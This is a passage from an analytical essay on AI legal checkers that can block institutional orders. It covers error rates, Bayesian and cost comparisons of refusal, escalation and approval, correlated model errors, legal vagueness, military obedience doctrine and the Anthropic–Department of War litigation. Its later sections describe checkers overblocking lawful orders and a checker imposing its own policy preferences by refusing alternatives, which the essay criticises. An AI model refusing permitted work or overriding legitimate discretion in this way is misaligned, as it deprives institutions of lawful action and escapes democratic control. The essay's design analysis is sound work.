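In about 45 per cent of the 100 violations that Hui and his co-authors examined, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In another 25 per cent it read the notice but used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed that the client had already bought the rights. A checker whose only task is to look for legal problems should avoid most failures of the first kind, but it could still assume that the client had the rights. The benchmark covers one narrow part of American law, where a line of metadata settles the question, and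 orders from ministries will rarely be that simple.

### What a block means

None of these studies reports the share of illegal orders that a checker misses or the share of lawful orders that it blocks, the two numbers a designer needs most. Even if a checker caught 90 per cent of illegal orders and wrongly blocked only 5 per cent of lawful ones, the probability that a blocked order is illegal would still depend on what share of the institution's orders are illegal.

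Suppose a ministry gives 10,000 orders and 1 per cent of them are illegal. The checker blocks 90 of the 100 illegal orders. It also blocks 495 of the 9,900 lawful ones. Only 90 of the 585 blocked orders are therefore illegal, or about 15 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

$$P(\text{illegal} \mid \text{block}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

A block is still informative, since it raises the chance that an order is unlawful from 1 to 15 per cent. But about five out of six blocks are wrongful. Under default-deny, the ministry would lose 495 lawful orders to stop 90 unlawful ones.

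The result changes a lot with the share of orders that are illegal:

| Share of all orders that are illegal | Share of blocked orders that are illegal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

Nobody knows what share of a real ministry's orders are unlawful, and it will vary by type of order. Routine payments are nearly always lawful, but few generals have lawful reasons to send armed units to their own capital without government authority. A block on such a troop order is therefore much stronger evidence that the order is unlawful than a block on a payment, even if the same checker issues both.

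Reducing false alarms would raise the share of blocked orders that are illegal more than catching the last few illegal orders would. If the checker wrongly blocked 1 per cent of lawful orders instead of 5 per cent, 48 per cent of blocked orders would be illegal. If it caught every illegal order but still blocked 5 per cent of lawful ones, that share would rise to only 17 per cent.

A deadlock also requires the institution to insist on the blocked order, which is further evidence about whether the order is legal. Suppose the ministry is honest, rereads each blocked order, and insists on 80 per cent of the lawful ones but only 40 per cent of the illegal ones. That leaves 396 lawful and 36 illegal orders in deadlock, so the illegal share falls to about 8 per cent. A ministry that wants to break the law might instead insist on 90 per cent of its illegal orders and only half of the lawful ones.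 About 25 per cent of deadlocked orders would then be illegal. The reviewers should therefore keep a record of how each institution's past deadlocks ended.

These calculations also test whether the checker's estimates are accurate. If the checker gives each blocked order at least an 80 per cent chance of being illegal, but later decisions show that only 15 per cent of those orders were, it is badly overconfident. Its operator should correct the estimates before anyone uses them to choose between deadlock rules.

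Under all three deadlock rules, the agent carries out the ten illegal orders that the checker missed, because they never cause a deadlock. Catching them requires a better checker, or someone who also examines a sample of the orders it passes.

### The expected cost of each rule

A designer can compare the rules by their expected harm, which is the harm of each mistake multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the deadlocked order is illegal, *L* the harm of a wrongful approval and *B* the harm of a wrongful block. Let *h* be the burden of a review, including any harm from the delay, and *e* the share of cases that reviewers get wrong.

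If the agent refuses, harm follows only if the order was lawful. If it obeys, harm follows only if the order was unlawful. Escalation always costs *h*, and the reviewers' mistakes add a fraction *e* of both harms:

$$\text{Deny: } (1-p)B \qquad \text{Allow: } pL \qquad \text{Escalate: } h + e\,[\,pL + (1-p)B\,]$$

Suppose *L* is 100, *B* is 20, *h* is 2 and *e* is 0.1. The units don't matter, as long as they are the same for all the harms.

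| Chance of illegality | Deny | Allow | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.6 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 17.0 | 15.0 | 5.2 |
| 60% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 8.8 |

The agent should obey when the chance that the order is illegal is 2 per cent, because that risk is too small to justify a review. It should refuse at 60 per cent. In between, it should escalate, which is much better than either obeying or refusing.

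The exact limits come from setting the costs equal to each other. Escalation costs less than allowing the order when

$$p > \frac{h + eB}{(1-e)L + eB} = \frac{4}{92} \approx 0.04$$

and less than denying it when

$$p < \frac{(1-e)B - h}{eL + (1-e)B} = \frac{16}{28} \approx 0.57$$

Escalation is therefore the best rule when the chance of illegality is between about 4 and 57 per cent. In the ministry example, a typical blocked order has a 15 per cent chance of being illegal, which is well inside that range.

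If a review costs 15 instead of 2, the lower limit rises to 0.18 and the upper limit falls to 0.11. No value of *p* can be above 0.18 and below 0.11, so escalation is never the best rule. A review is worth most when the other two rules cost the same, which happens at *p* = *B*/(*L* + *B*), or about 17 per cent. Even there, it is worthwhile only if it costs less than

$$h_{\max} = (1-2e)\,\frac{LB}{L+B} \approx 13.3$$

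A review loses all its value at *e* = 0.5, when the reviewers might as well toss a coin.

An error rate of 10 per cent for the reviewers may be optimistic. When Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys mark a sample of the models' answers, the attorneys agreed on only about 83 per cent of individual items. Deadlocked orders will also be harder to judge than average. If the reviewers are wrong 30 per cent of the time, escalation is best only between about 11 and 27 per cent. A backlog would narrow the range further by raising *h*.

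Without escalation, the choice depends only on whether *p* is above or below *B*/(*L* + *B*), which is also the right threshold *t* for a checker whose blocks nobody can lift. The harms differ so much between orders that using a single threshold for all of them would be a mistake. In the flood case, suppose a wrongful approval does 20 units of damage to fields and a wrongful block does 1,000 to the town. The agent should then open the gate unless the order is more than 98 per cent likely to be illegal. Reviewers could improve on that decision only if they answered in time, since missing the deadline would make *h* enormous.

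For the troop order, suppose a wrongful approval does 10,000 units of harm and a wrongful block does 100. With no reviewers, the agent should refuse if the chance of illegality is above 1 per cent. If it can escalate to reviewers who make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, and each review does 2 units of harm, it should refuse outright above about 8 per cent. A review does far less harm than a coup, but the reviewers would wrongly approve one coup in ten. Requiring several independent confirmations would reduce that risk and make escalation worthwhile again.

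The formulas count a correct block as harmless, which is not always true. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automated compliance could give rarely enforced rules an effect that legislators never intended. A checker might correctly block thousands of orders over trivial breaches that no court or regulator would have pursued. For those breaches, it may be better to record the problem and let the order proceed than to apply any of the three rules.

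### Two checkers in series or in parallel

Whether adding another checker reduces mistakes depends on how the designer combines the checkers. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two organisations that have to choose between good and bad projects and sometimes misjudge them. In a "hierarchy", two screeners work in series, and a project needs approval from both. In a "polyarchy", the screeners work in parallel, so a project that one rejects can go to the other, and a single approval is enough.

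Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of unlawful orders and wrongly block 5 per cent of lawful ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve an order, 1 per cent of unlawful orders pass (0.1 × 0.1) and the checkers block 9.75 per cent of lawful ones (1 − 0.95²). If one approval is enough, 19 per cent of unlawful orders pass (1 − 0.9²), but the checkers block only 0.25 per cent of lawful ones (0.05 × 0.05).

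Sah and Stiglitz showed that neither arrangement is always better. Screening in series works better when bad projects are common or very harmful, and screening in parallel works better when most projects are good. With the earlier harm values of 100 and 20, letting either checker approve causes less harm on average when fewer than about 10 per cent of all orders are illegal, and requiring both causes less above that. A ministry that mostly gives lawful orders would do better with a second checker that can release blocked orders. Autonomous weapons need checkers in series, because one wrongful approval can be catastrophic.

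Escalation is a parallel arrangement, because an order goes ahead if either the checker or the human reviewers approve it. The reviewers see only blocked orders, so they can release a lawful order but can't stop an unlawful one the checker has passed. They will therefore reduce wrongful blocks but add some wrongful approvals. Designers who want human review to make the system stricter also have to send the reviewers some of the orders that the checker passed.

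### Errors that models share

The arithmetic so far is based on independent mistakes, but AI models often make the same ones. In the Colombian test, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A majority vote of all fifteen scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because models that chose the same wrong option could outnumber those that chose the right one.

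Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges fail together when choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no tendency to fail together and 1 means they always do. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

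These were general questions rather than legal ones, but the figure can show roughly how much the benefit of a second checker might shrink. If each checker misses a fraction *m* of unlawful orders and the correlation is *ρ*, both miss the same order with probability

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m) = 0.01 + 0.56 \times 0.09 \approx 0.06$$

Applying the same correlation to false alarms gives the following results:

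| | One checker | Both must approve | Either may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders passed, independent errors | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Unlawful orders passed, correlation 0.56 | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| Lawful orders stopped, independent errors | 5% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Lawful orders stopped, correlation 0.56 | 5% | 7.1% | 2.9% |

Both arrangements now perform more like a single checker. Requiring two approvals lets through six times as many unlawful orders as in the simple calculation, though it also blocks fewer lawful ones.

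Buying the models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference in shared errors between frontier models from the same provider and those from different providers. Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with open-weight judges (a correlation of 0.07). But the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a vote of the three frontier models was more accurate than a vote that included the weaker ones.

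Models sometimes disagree sharply on questions of judgment. Vanderbilt Law School describes an experiment on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arises and the other side can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended a breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. Lawyers disagree on this question too. Models that differ over what someone should do can still share blind spots about what the law says, so such disagreement doesn't prove that two checkers would catch each other's legal errors.

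A different kind of reviewer is probably more useful than a third similar model. Simpson and colleagues have language models write a statute's rules as code, which a conventional program then applies the same way every time. Such a program could still contain a misreading of the statute, but it wouldn't omit a nested exception halfway through a case. A person who reads the original files can notice a false fact that would mislead any number of checkers. Designers can measure how much adding a different kind of reviewer helps by giving every reviewer the same decided cases and counting the mistakes they share.

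### When rights are at stake

Calculating expected harm means adding together harms to different people, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose an agency orders the detention of 1,000 people, each order has a 10 per cent chance of being illegal, and the harms are still 100 for a wrongful approval and 20 for a wrongful block. Without reviewers, the expected harm per order is 10 if the order is allowed and 18 if it is blocked, so allowing them all minimises expected harm. The agency then jails about 100 people unlawfully. Detaining the other 900 on time does not help those 100, and a court would not accept it as a reason to keep them in jail.

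A designer could raise *L* until the formula protected those 100 people, but the outcome would then depend on the choice of *L*. An agency that set the harm of unlawful detention at 20 instead of 100 would raise the threshold for refusing from 17 to 50 per cent without any change in the law. A legislature or a court should therefore set and publish these values. The problem is less serious for the troop order. People may disagree about whether a coup is a hundred or ten thousand times as bad as a delayed deployment, but in either case the agent should refuse at any plausible chance of illegality.

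Any threshold for blocking orders involves a trade-off between wrongful approvals and wrongful blocks, even if the people who set it refuse to put numbers on rights. Blocking when the chance of illegality is at least *t* implies that a wrongful approval is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a wrongful block. A threshold of 10 per cent implies that it is nine times as bad, and a threshold of 90 per cent implies that it is one-ninth as bad. Criminal law involves a similar choice. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means convicting only when the chance of guilt is above ten in eleven, or about 91 per cent.

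The law can also treat some rights as limits instead of costs. A legislature could forbid the agent from carrying out certain blocked orders, such as detention without a legal basis, however useful they might be, and apply the cost formulas only to the rest. That would protect the 100 detainees better than a larger *L*. But somebody still has to decide whether a particular detention has a legal basis, and the checker can get that wrong too. If it wrongly blocks the detention of a violent offender, he may go on to hurt other people, who also have rights.

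## Legal vagueness

The law sometimes doesn't settle whether it forbids what the institution wants to do. The calculations so far leave out such cases, because they treat every order as either lawful or unlawful and rely on the checker to find out which. A better checker would make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't resolve cases that the law leaves open.

### Three kinds of doubt

Suppose the statute behind the benefits order bars the ministry from paying a household that has "persistently failed" to report its income. The ministry interprets this to cover anyone who reported late twice in a year, but the checker interprets it to cover only people who have stopped reporting altogether, so it blocks the order.

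The checker may simply not know the law. Perhaps an appeal court defined "persistently" in 2019 and the checker's search missed the judgment. More research would cure that. Alternatively, competent lawyers may have read everything and still disagree, for example about whether a definition in a neighbouring section applies here. It is also possible that the law has no settled answer, because no court has ever said how many late reports are persistent and nothing in the statute or its history implies a number. (A statute that openly lets the ministry choose is different again, since it leaves no doubt that either choice is legal.)

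The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why the last situation is common. General words have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of unclear ones. His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought a judge has to choose in penumbra cases, guided by the rule's purpose. In the benefits case, a household that ignored twelve monthly reminders is in the core of "persistently failed", and one that was late twice is in the penumbra.

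Timothy Endicott argued in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that the penumbra has no sharp edge either. He imagined a million organisers of outdoor parties, all charged under an English law against playing loud music at night that is likely to cause serious distress. Each plays the music very slightly more quietly than the one before. The first is clearly guilty and the last clearly isn't. The law doesn't identify any organiser as the first innocent one, but a court still has to convict or acquit each of them.

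The same would happen if someone lined up the 40,000 households by how late their reports were. This is a problem for a designer who wants the checker to handle clear and unclear cases differently, because some cases will be borderline between clear and unclear.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's most prominent critic, denied that judges run out of law in this way. He thought that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. If he was right, unsettled law is a deep disagreement that somebody could in principle resolve. But this makes little difference to a deadlock, because a ministry that must act the same day can't use a right answer that skilled lawyers can't agree on.

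If the checker's doubt comes from ignorance, it should return *no answer* and keep looking, not block the order. A designer can test for ignorance by giving the same file to several checkers or lawyers with plenty of time. If their answers converge, the first checker was missing something. If their answers still differ, more research probably won't help, and somebody with authority has to decide.

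The checker could also split the 40,000 households into groups. It could pass the suspension for the 3,000 that ignored every reminder and block it for the rest, which would limit the deadlock to the households whose position is unclear.

### How much doubt should block an order

A checker could apply at least four different standards:

- *Any doubt*: it blocks an order if there is any serious chance that the order is illegal.
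- *More likely than not*: it blocks if that chance is above 50 per cent.
- *No colourable argument*: it blocks only if nobody could make a respectable legal argument for the order.
- *Manifest illegality*: it blocks only if the illegality is obvious, even to someone who isn't a lawyer.

Here, "any doubt" means a chance above 5 per cent that the order is unlawful. The phrase can't be taken literally, because a capable model will find some argument against almost every order.

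A colourable argument doesn't have to be a good one, so an order that is 90 per cent likely to be illegal can still have one behind it. The institution can also produce such arguments itself. In 2002, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in a memorandum that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. Until the office withdrew the memorandum in 2004, an interrogator could cite it to defend treatment that many people would call manifestly illegal.

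Suppose the chance of illegality is 60 per cent for the benefits order, 30 per cent for the flood order and 95 per cent for the troop order. The four standards then give these results:

| Standard | Benefits order | Flood order | Troop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any doubt | Block | Block | Block |
| More likely than not | Block | Pass | Block |
| No colourable argument | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the general can cite an emergency power |
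| Manifest illegality | Pass | Pass | Pass, unless the order is criminal on its face |

The troop order is surprisingly hard to identify as illegal. An American general could point to a Pentagon directive that lets commanders act temporarily against large, unexpected civil disturbances when they cannot get the President's authorisation in time. If he says that foreign agents have infiltrated the government, he can also explain why he didn't ask. The argument is bad, but it may be colourable. And an order to drive to the capital and guard some buildings doesn't look like a crime to anyone who believes the general, because its illegality depends on facts that the order doesn't mention.

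The choice of standard can matter more than the choice of deadlock rule. Suppose a ministry gives 1,000 orders, some of them in areas where the law is vague:

| Chance that each order is illegal | Number of orders | Expected number illegal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 40% | 70 | 28 |
| 70% | 25 | 17.5 |
| 98% | 5 | 4.9 |

If the checker blocks every order it rates as more than 5 per cent likely to be illegal, it stops 300 orders, about 70 of them illegal and 230 lawful, and the ministry loses a quarter of its lawful orders. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the checker stops 30 orders, about 22 of them illegal, and lets 55 illegal ones through. If the threshold is 95 per cent, roughly equivalent to manifest illegality, it stops five orders and lets more than 70 illegal ones through.

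Default-deny with no override would paralyse the ministry at the lowest threshold but hardly affect it at the highest. An institution negotiating over such a system could therefore agree to a block that nobody can lift and still get most of what it wants by raising the threshold. Vague law makes this easier because it puts more orders into the middle rows of the table, where the standards disagree.

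### Manifestly unlawful orders

Armies have long used the highest of these standards. Courts developed it to decide whether to punish soldiers who had obeyed criminal orders. In 1918, a German submarine sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* and then fired on the lifeboats. Two of its officers told a court in Leipzig in 1921 that they had followed their commander's orders. The court accepted that subordinates can generally assume an order is legal, but it convicted both men because everybody knows that killing defenceless people in lifeboats is against the law.

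In 1956, Israeli border police shot nearly fifty Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work and didn't know about a new curfew. The judge who convicted several of the policemen wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court contains a similar rule. Soldiers accused of war crimes can plead superior orders only if they had a legal duty to obey the order, they didn't know it was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

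In doubtful cases, the doctrine favours obedience. Under the American *Manual for Courts-Martial*, soldiers may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and they disobey it at their own peril, unless it is patently illegal. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) contrasts the United States, where soldiers may refuse only clearly unlawful orders, with Germany, where an order must also respect human dignity and serve an official purpose.

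Good reasons support this deference. A private under fire can't look up the law or see what the commander sees, so it would be unfair to punish him for missing a subtle illegality. An army where everyone argues about orders also loses battles. And elected civilians can't control an army whose officers obey only the orders they find legally convincing.

The argument from fairness doesn't carry over to an AI checker, because the checker can read the relevant statutes in seconds and won't be imprisoned for a mistake. The doctrine also excuses only the soldier. An order that is unlawful, but not manifestly so, is still unlawful, and the commander who gave it can still be guilty. A designer who copies the military standard is using a rule about whom to punish to decide whether the act should happen.

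Speed is also a weaker reason for deference, except in combat. Civilian control is a better one, and it applies to machines at least as much as to generals. If a checker refused every order it had mild legal doubts about, its operator would gain a great deal of power over the elected government.

If "manifest" illegality means illegality that is obvious to the checker, the standard will get stricter with every new model. Germany's exception for recognisable offences has the same problem. "Manifest" should therefore mean obvious to an ordinary officer or official who knows the facts.

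Grimal and Pollard propose giving machines much more power to refuse orders than soldiers have. A military AI system would check whether an order complies with the laws of war, and would reject even a lawful order if it found signs of human error or of motives such as revenge. Several separate systems would each make one determination. They compare this to the anti-stall mechanism that corrects a pilot's mistake, though they acknowledge that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max. A legal checker shouldn't have this wider power, because an angry commander can still give a lawful order, and refusing it because of his mood goes beyond checking the law.

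Orders to use force at home are especially difficult. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) studies presidential orders that look lawful but give a senior officer reason to doubt their constitutionality. Maurer, a former army lawyer, finds that statutes and professional norms give such an officer little guidance, and proposes a narrow "safe harbor" law to protect some refusals. The main precedent, *Martin v. Mott* (1827), does not help the officer. In that case, which arose from a militiaman's refusal to serve in the War of 1812, the Supreme Court held that the President alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia, and that subordinates have no right to review his decision.

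This precedent would help a president who gave the troop order, but not a general who gave it on his own initiative. If the decision belongs to the President alone, a general can't make it for him. The checker would therefore do best to find out whether the President has authorised the deployment, which is far easier to establish than whether there are foreign agents in the government.

### The "all lawful purposes" dispute

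A dispute in the United States shows how important the handling of doubtful uses can be. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even where the law allowed them. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see directly how the department used the model.

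In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and gave it three days to agree.

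Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth also moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" with some added promises. The essay *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, quotes these promises and finds them nearly empty. One promise stops OpenAI's system from controlling autonomous weapons on its own, but only where a law, a regulation or the department's policy already requires human control, and the department can rewrite its own policy. A later clause on domestic surveillance protects "U.S. persons and nationals", which leaves out foreign visitors and undocumented immigrants.

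The lawyer argues more broadly that very little in national security is clearly illegal. Few statutes limit which weapons the military may use, and those that do concern things like chemical weapons and mines. Court decisions are also few, especially about new technology. An act that is only arguably illegal doesn't breach a contract that permits lawful purposes. The essay gives the example of autonomous drones waiting in every country with orders to kill its leader whenever they calculate that this would serve American interests. The lawyer thinks this should be illegal, but expects the department would have a colourable legal argument for it.

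That conclusion depends on which law the checker applies. The United Nations Charter forbids attacking another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, so a checker that applied international law would have much clearer grounds for blocking the drones. But American courts rarely enforce the Charter against a president, and the department would presumably want a checker that applied only the law its own lawyers recognise. The essay is also the opinion of one person who is openly sceptical of the department's leadership. Still, it is hard to dispute the essay's main point that a checker would block almost nothing in this field if it blocked only orders with no colourable legal argument behind them.

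Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August she decided most of the case for Anthropic. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

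Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court for the District of Columbia declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. In its order, the text of which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court traces the designation to Anthropic's refusal.

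On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

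These cases concern how the government treated a supplier, and don't settle whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would be lawful. But they matter to anyone who wants to give a ministry or an army a checker it can't overrule. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department by arguing that a supplier of essential AI shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. This is a fair objection to a private company's own rules, but a weaker one to a checker that applies only the law. Even so, if the department decides what is lawful, it will treat every block it disagrees with as interference with a lawful use. The checker therefore needs a basis in statute, because a clause negotiated by the supplier would put it in the position Anthropic was in.

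### Predicting what a court would decide

When the law is unsettled, it isn't obvious what a "60 per cent" chance of illegality means. If the statute doesn't say how late is too late, there is no hidden fact for the checker to be 60 per cent sure of. One answer is to define the number as the checker's estimate of the probability that a court would hold the order unlawful. The checker then blocks the order if the number is above the threshold.

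Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that by "the law" he meant prophecies of what courts will do. H. L. A. Hart objected that this account is incomplete, since a judge deciding a case isn't trying to predict their own decision. But the checker's position is closer to that of a lawyer advising a client than to that of a judge, and clients mostly want to know what a court would decide.

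*Law-Following AI* considers this test as an alternative to letting an AI system rely on its own legal judgment, which might lead it to reach and act on radically unorthodox conclusions. Forecasting ties the system to an institution that people already accept as the authority on what the law means. Outsiders can also compare the forecasts with later rulings.

The test works tolerably for the benefits order, because courts often hear welfare disputes. The article's most important objection is that courts will never hear some questions about the executive's powers. The former CIA lawyer says this is common in national security, because before an attack perhaps nobody has suffered the kind of injury that entitles them to sue, and afterwards judges may call the matter a political question. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, describes a similar gap in ordinary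 government. It warns that one appeals panel's reading of a Supreme Court precedent could let the executive avoid review of some constitutional claims by citing almost any statute that gave it discretion.

The checker should forecast what a court would decide if it had to rule on the merits. If it forecast only the chance of losing in court, it would pass any order that no court will review, since such an order cannot lose. That would be disastrous, because the checker would be most lenient where nobody else is checking. What a court would decide is a coherent question even for these orders, but the checker will have few past decisions to learn from, so its answers will be less reliable and much harder to verify.

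*Law-Following AI* lists some things an agent must not count on when it forecasts a legal outcome: bribing or intimidating a judge, hiding evidence, committing perjury, or persuading the President to grant a pardon. American federal courts make forecasts under similar limits. When they must apply state law to a question the state's courts haven't settled, they make an "*Erie* guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. They can study that court's past reasoning, but they can't base the guess on a rumour that its swing justice takes bribes.

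For a ministry, the less dramatic ways of avoiding a court ruling matter more. The checker shouldn't rate the benefits order as more likely to be upheld because poor households rarely sue, or because the ministry could quietly settle the few strong cases before they reach a judge. It should imagine a court that has all the relevant facts and competent lawyers on both sides.

A checker that predicts court rulings also needs to know which court to predict. A checker asked in February whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk would have needed to predict two sets of judges, who later reached opposite results under different statutes. Even within the Washington court, the outcome may depend on whether three judges or all of them decide. Predicting the ruling of the highest court that could hear the case would at least give one answer, and would stop an institution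 from shopping for a friendly judge. But that court may not rule for years, and the first court's interim order matters more to the households.

*Law-Following AI* raises another problem with relying on one court. If a single trial judge's ruling changed how every government AI agent read a statute, one eccentric or mistaken decision could have enormous effects overnight. Human officials would have adopted the change over months, and some would have appealed first. The article suggests that three judges, chosen at random from around the country, might hear disputes about the law that governs these agents.

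### Taking some legal risk

If agents refused every doubtful order, some legal questions would never get an answer. Courts often clarify a vague statute only after someone has acted on one reading of it and been sued. *Law-Following AI* accepts that agents should sometimes do things they predict may be illegal, partly because nobody expects perfect compliance from people and partly because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

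Acting on an uncertain reading of the law is easier to accept when the person taking the risk also bears it. A company that tries an aggressive reading of a tax rule pays the penalty if it loses, but a ministry that does the same with the benefits order puts the risk on 40,000 households. Governments should therefore take legal risks only where they can compensate anyone who is hurt and where a court will hear the case afterwards. The flood order meets both conditions if the agency has the money to pay the farmers, but the troop order meets neither.

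The ministry could also reduce the risk by applying its reading to ten households instead of suspending 40,000 payments. It could keep paying those households an equivalent sum while the case lasts, fund their lawyers and ask for a quick ruling. The agent would then be carrying out a doubtful order, but at worst the ministry would lose some money. In countries such as Canada, where the government can put legal questions directly to the courts, the ministry needn't apply its reading to anyone.

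### Procedural limits where the law is thin

The law can regulate how an institution makes decisions even when it sets few clear rules about what the institution may do. The former CIA lawyer recommends limits of this kind for military contracts, and they would apply without proof that a use is illegal. A company could review new uses of its system and withdraw from bad ones, and people would have to take a meaningful part in decisions about autonomous weapons.

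O'Keefe gives a further reason to prefer procedure, which is that legislators can't write rules in advance for every situation an AI system will meet, but can much more easily assess a particular system in front of them. He compares his proposal for congressional approval to the Posse Comitatus Act, which forbids using the regular armed forces for domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. Because the Act requires that authorisation, it can work without a complete theory of when soldiers may police civilians.

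Procedural rules also suit a checker because it can often determine with a yes or no whether they were followed. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give people a hearing before it cuts off their welfare payments. A checker applying that rule to the benefits order wouldn't have to interpret "persistently failed". If the 40,000 households haven't had their hearings, the order is illegal on either reading of the statute and under every standard except perhaps manifest illegality.

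For the flood order, a statute could require the agency to record the forecast, warn the farms and name the official responsible. For the troop order, it could forbid armed units from entering the capital until the defence minister and the speaker of the legislature have both confirmed the deployment. Without both confirmations, the order would be manifestly illegal to any officer, whatever the general claimed about infiltration, so even the most deferential checker would block it.

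Procedures can become vague too. Six years after *Goldberg*, the same court decided that the government could stop disability benefits without holding a hearing first, so lawyers had to argue about which other benefits required one. "Meaningful" human involvement is at least as unclear as "persistently failed". An institution can also follow a procedure without taking it seriously, for example by giving each of 40,000 households a three-minute hearing. The most useful rules for a checker name a person, a deadline or a document. A legislature has to write them before an emergency, because a general won't agree during one that he needs two confirmations.

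## Legitimate discretion

A clear statute can still leave a decision open by giving it to the institution. Suppose that, besides the statute about households that have "persistently failed" to report their income, there is a second statute under which the minister "may" suspend payments for up to three months to any household whose report is more than sixty days late. The sixty-day threshold is clear, but "may" lets the minister suspend payments to all of the late households, some of them or none.

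The ministry and the checker disagree about what the law forbids under the "persistently failed" statute. Under the sixty-day statute, once they agree on which households are late, they can disagree only about whether suspending payments is a good idea, which isn't a question for a legal checker.

In a 1967 essay, *The Model of Rules*, Ronald Dworkin pointed out that people use "discretion" in different senses. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant has to use judgment, because the order doesn't define experience. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense. He also used "weak" for the discretion of an official whose decision nobody can reverse. But if the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men, the sergeant has discretion in a strong sense, since the order sets no standard for the choice.

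Strong discretion still has limits. Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut because it exists only as a space left open by surrounding restrictions. A sergeant told to pick any five men can't take six, and his superiors can criticise him if he chooses stupidly or out of spite.

A ministry deciding who has "persistently failed" has weak discretion, so a reviewer can find that it applied the standard wrongly. The minister using the sixty-day power has strong discretion within the legal limits. The checker should confirm that the reports are sixty days late and that the suspension ends within three months, and then normally pass the order. A legislature could also give the ministry the final say on who has persistently failed. The checker would then have to accept the ministry's answer even if it judged that answer wrong.

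### A checker with policy views

Suppose the minister orders the agent to suspend all 40,000 late households under the sixty-day statute. The checker calculates that telephone reminders would bring in more reports, cost less and cause less hardship, and it may well be right. If it blocks the order for that reason, and keeps blocking every plan it considers worse than telephone reminders, the minister will end up ordering the reminders, and the checker will have set the policy by blocking the alternatives.

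Voters cannot remove a checker as they can a minister. If every ministry used the same model, its leanings would also shape pensions, roads and policing at once, and they might shift whenever the operator updated the model.

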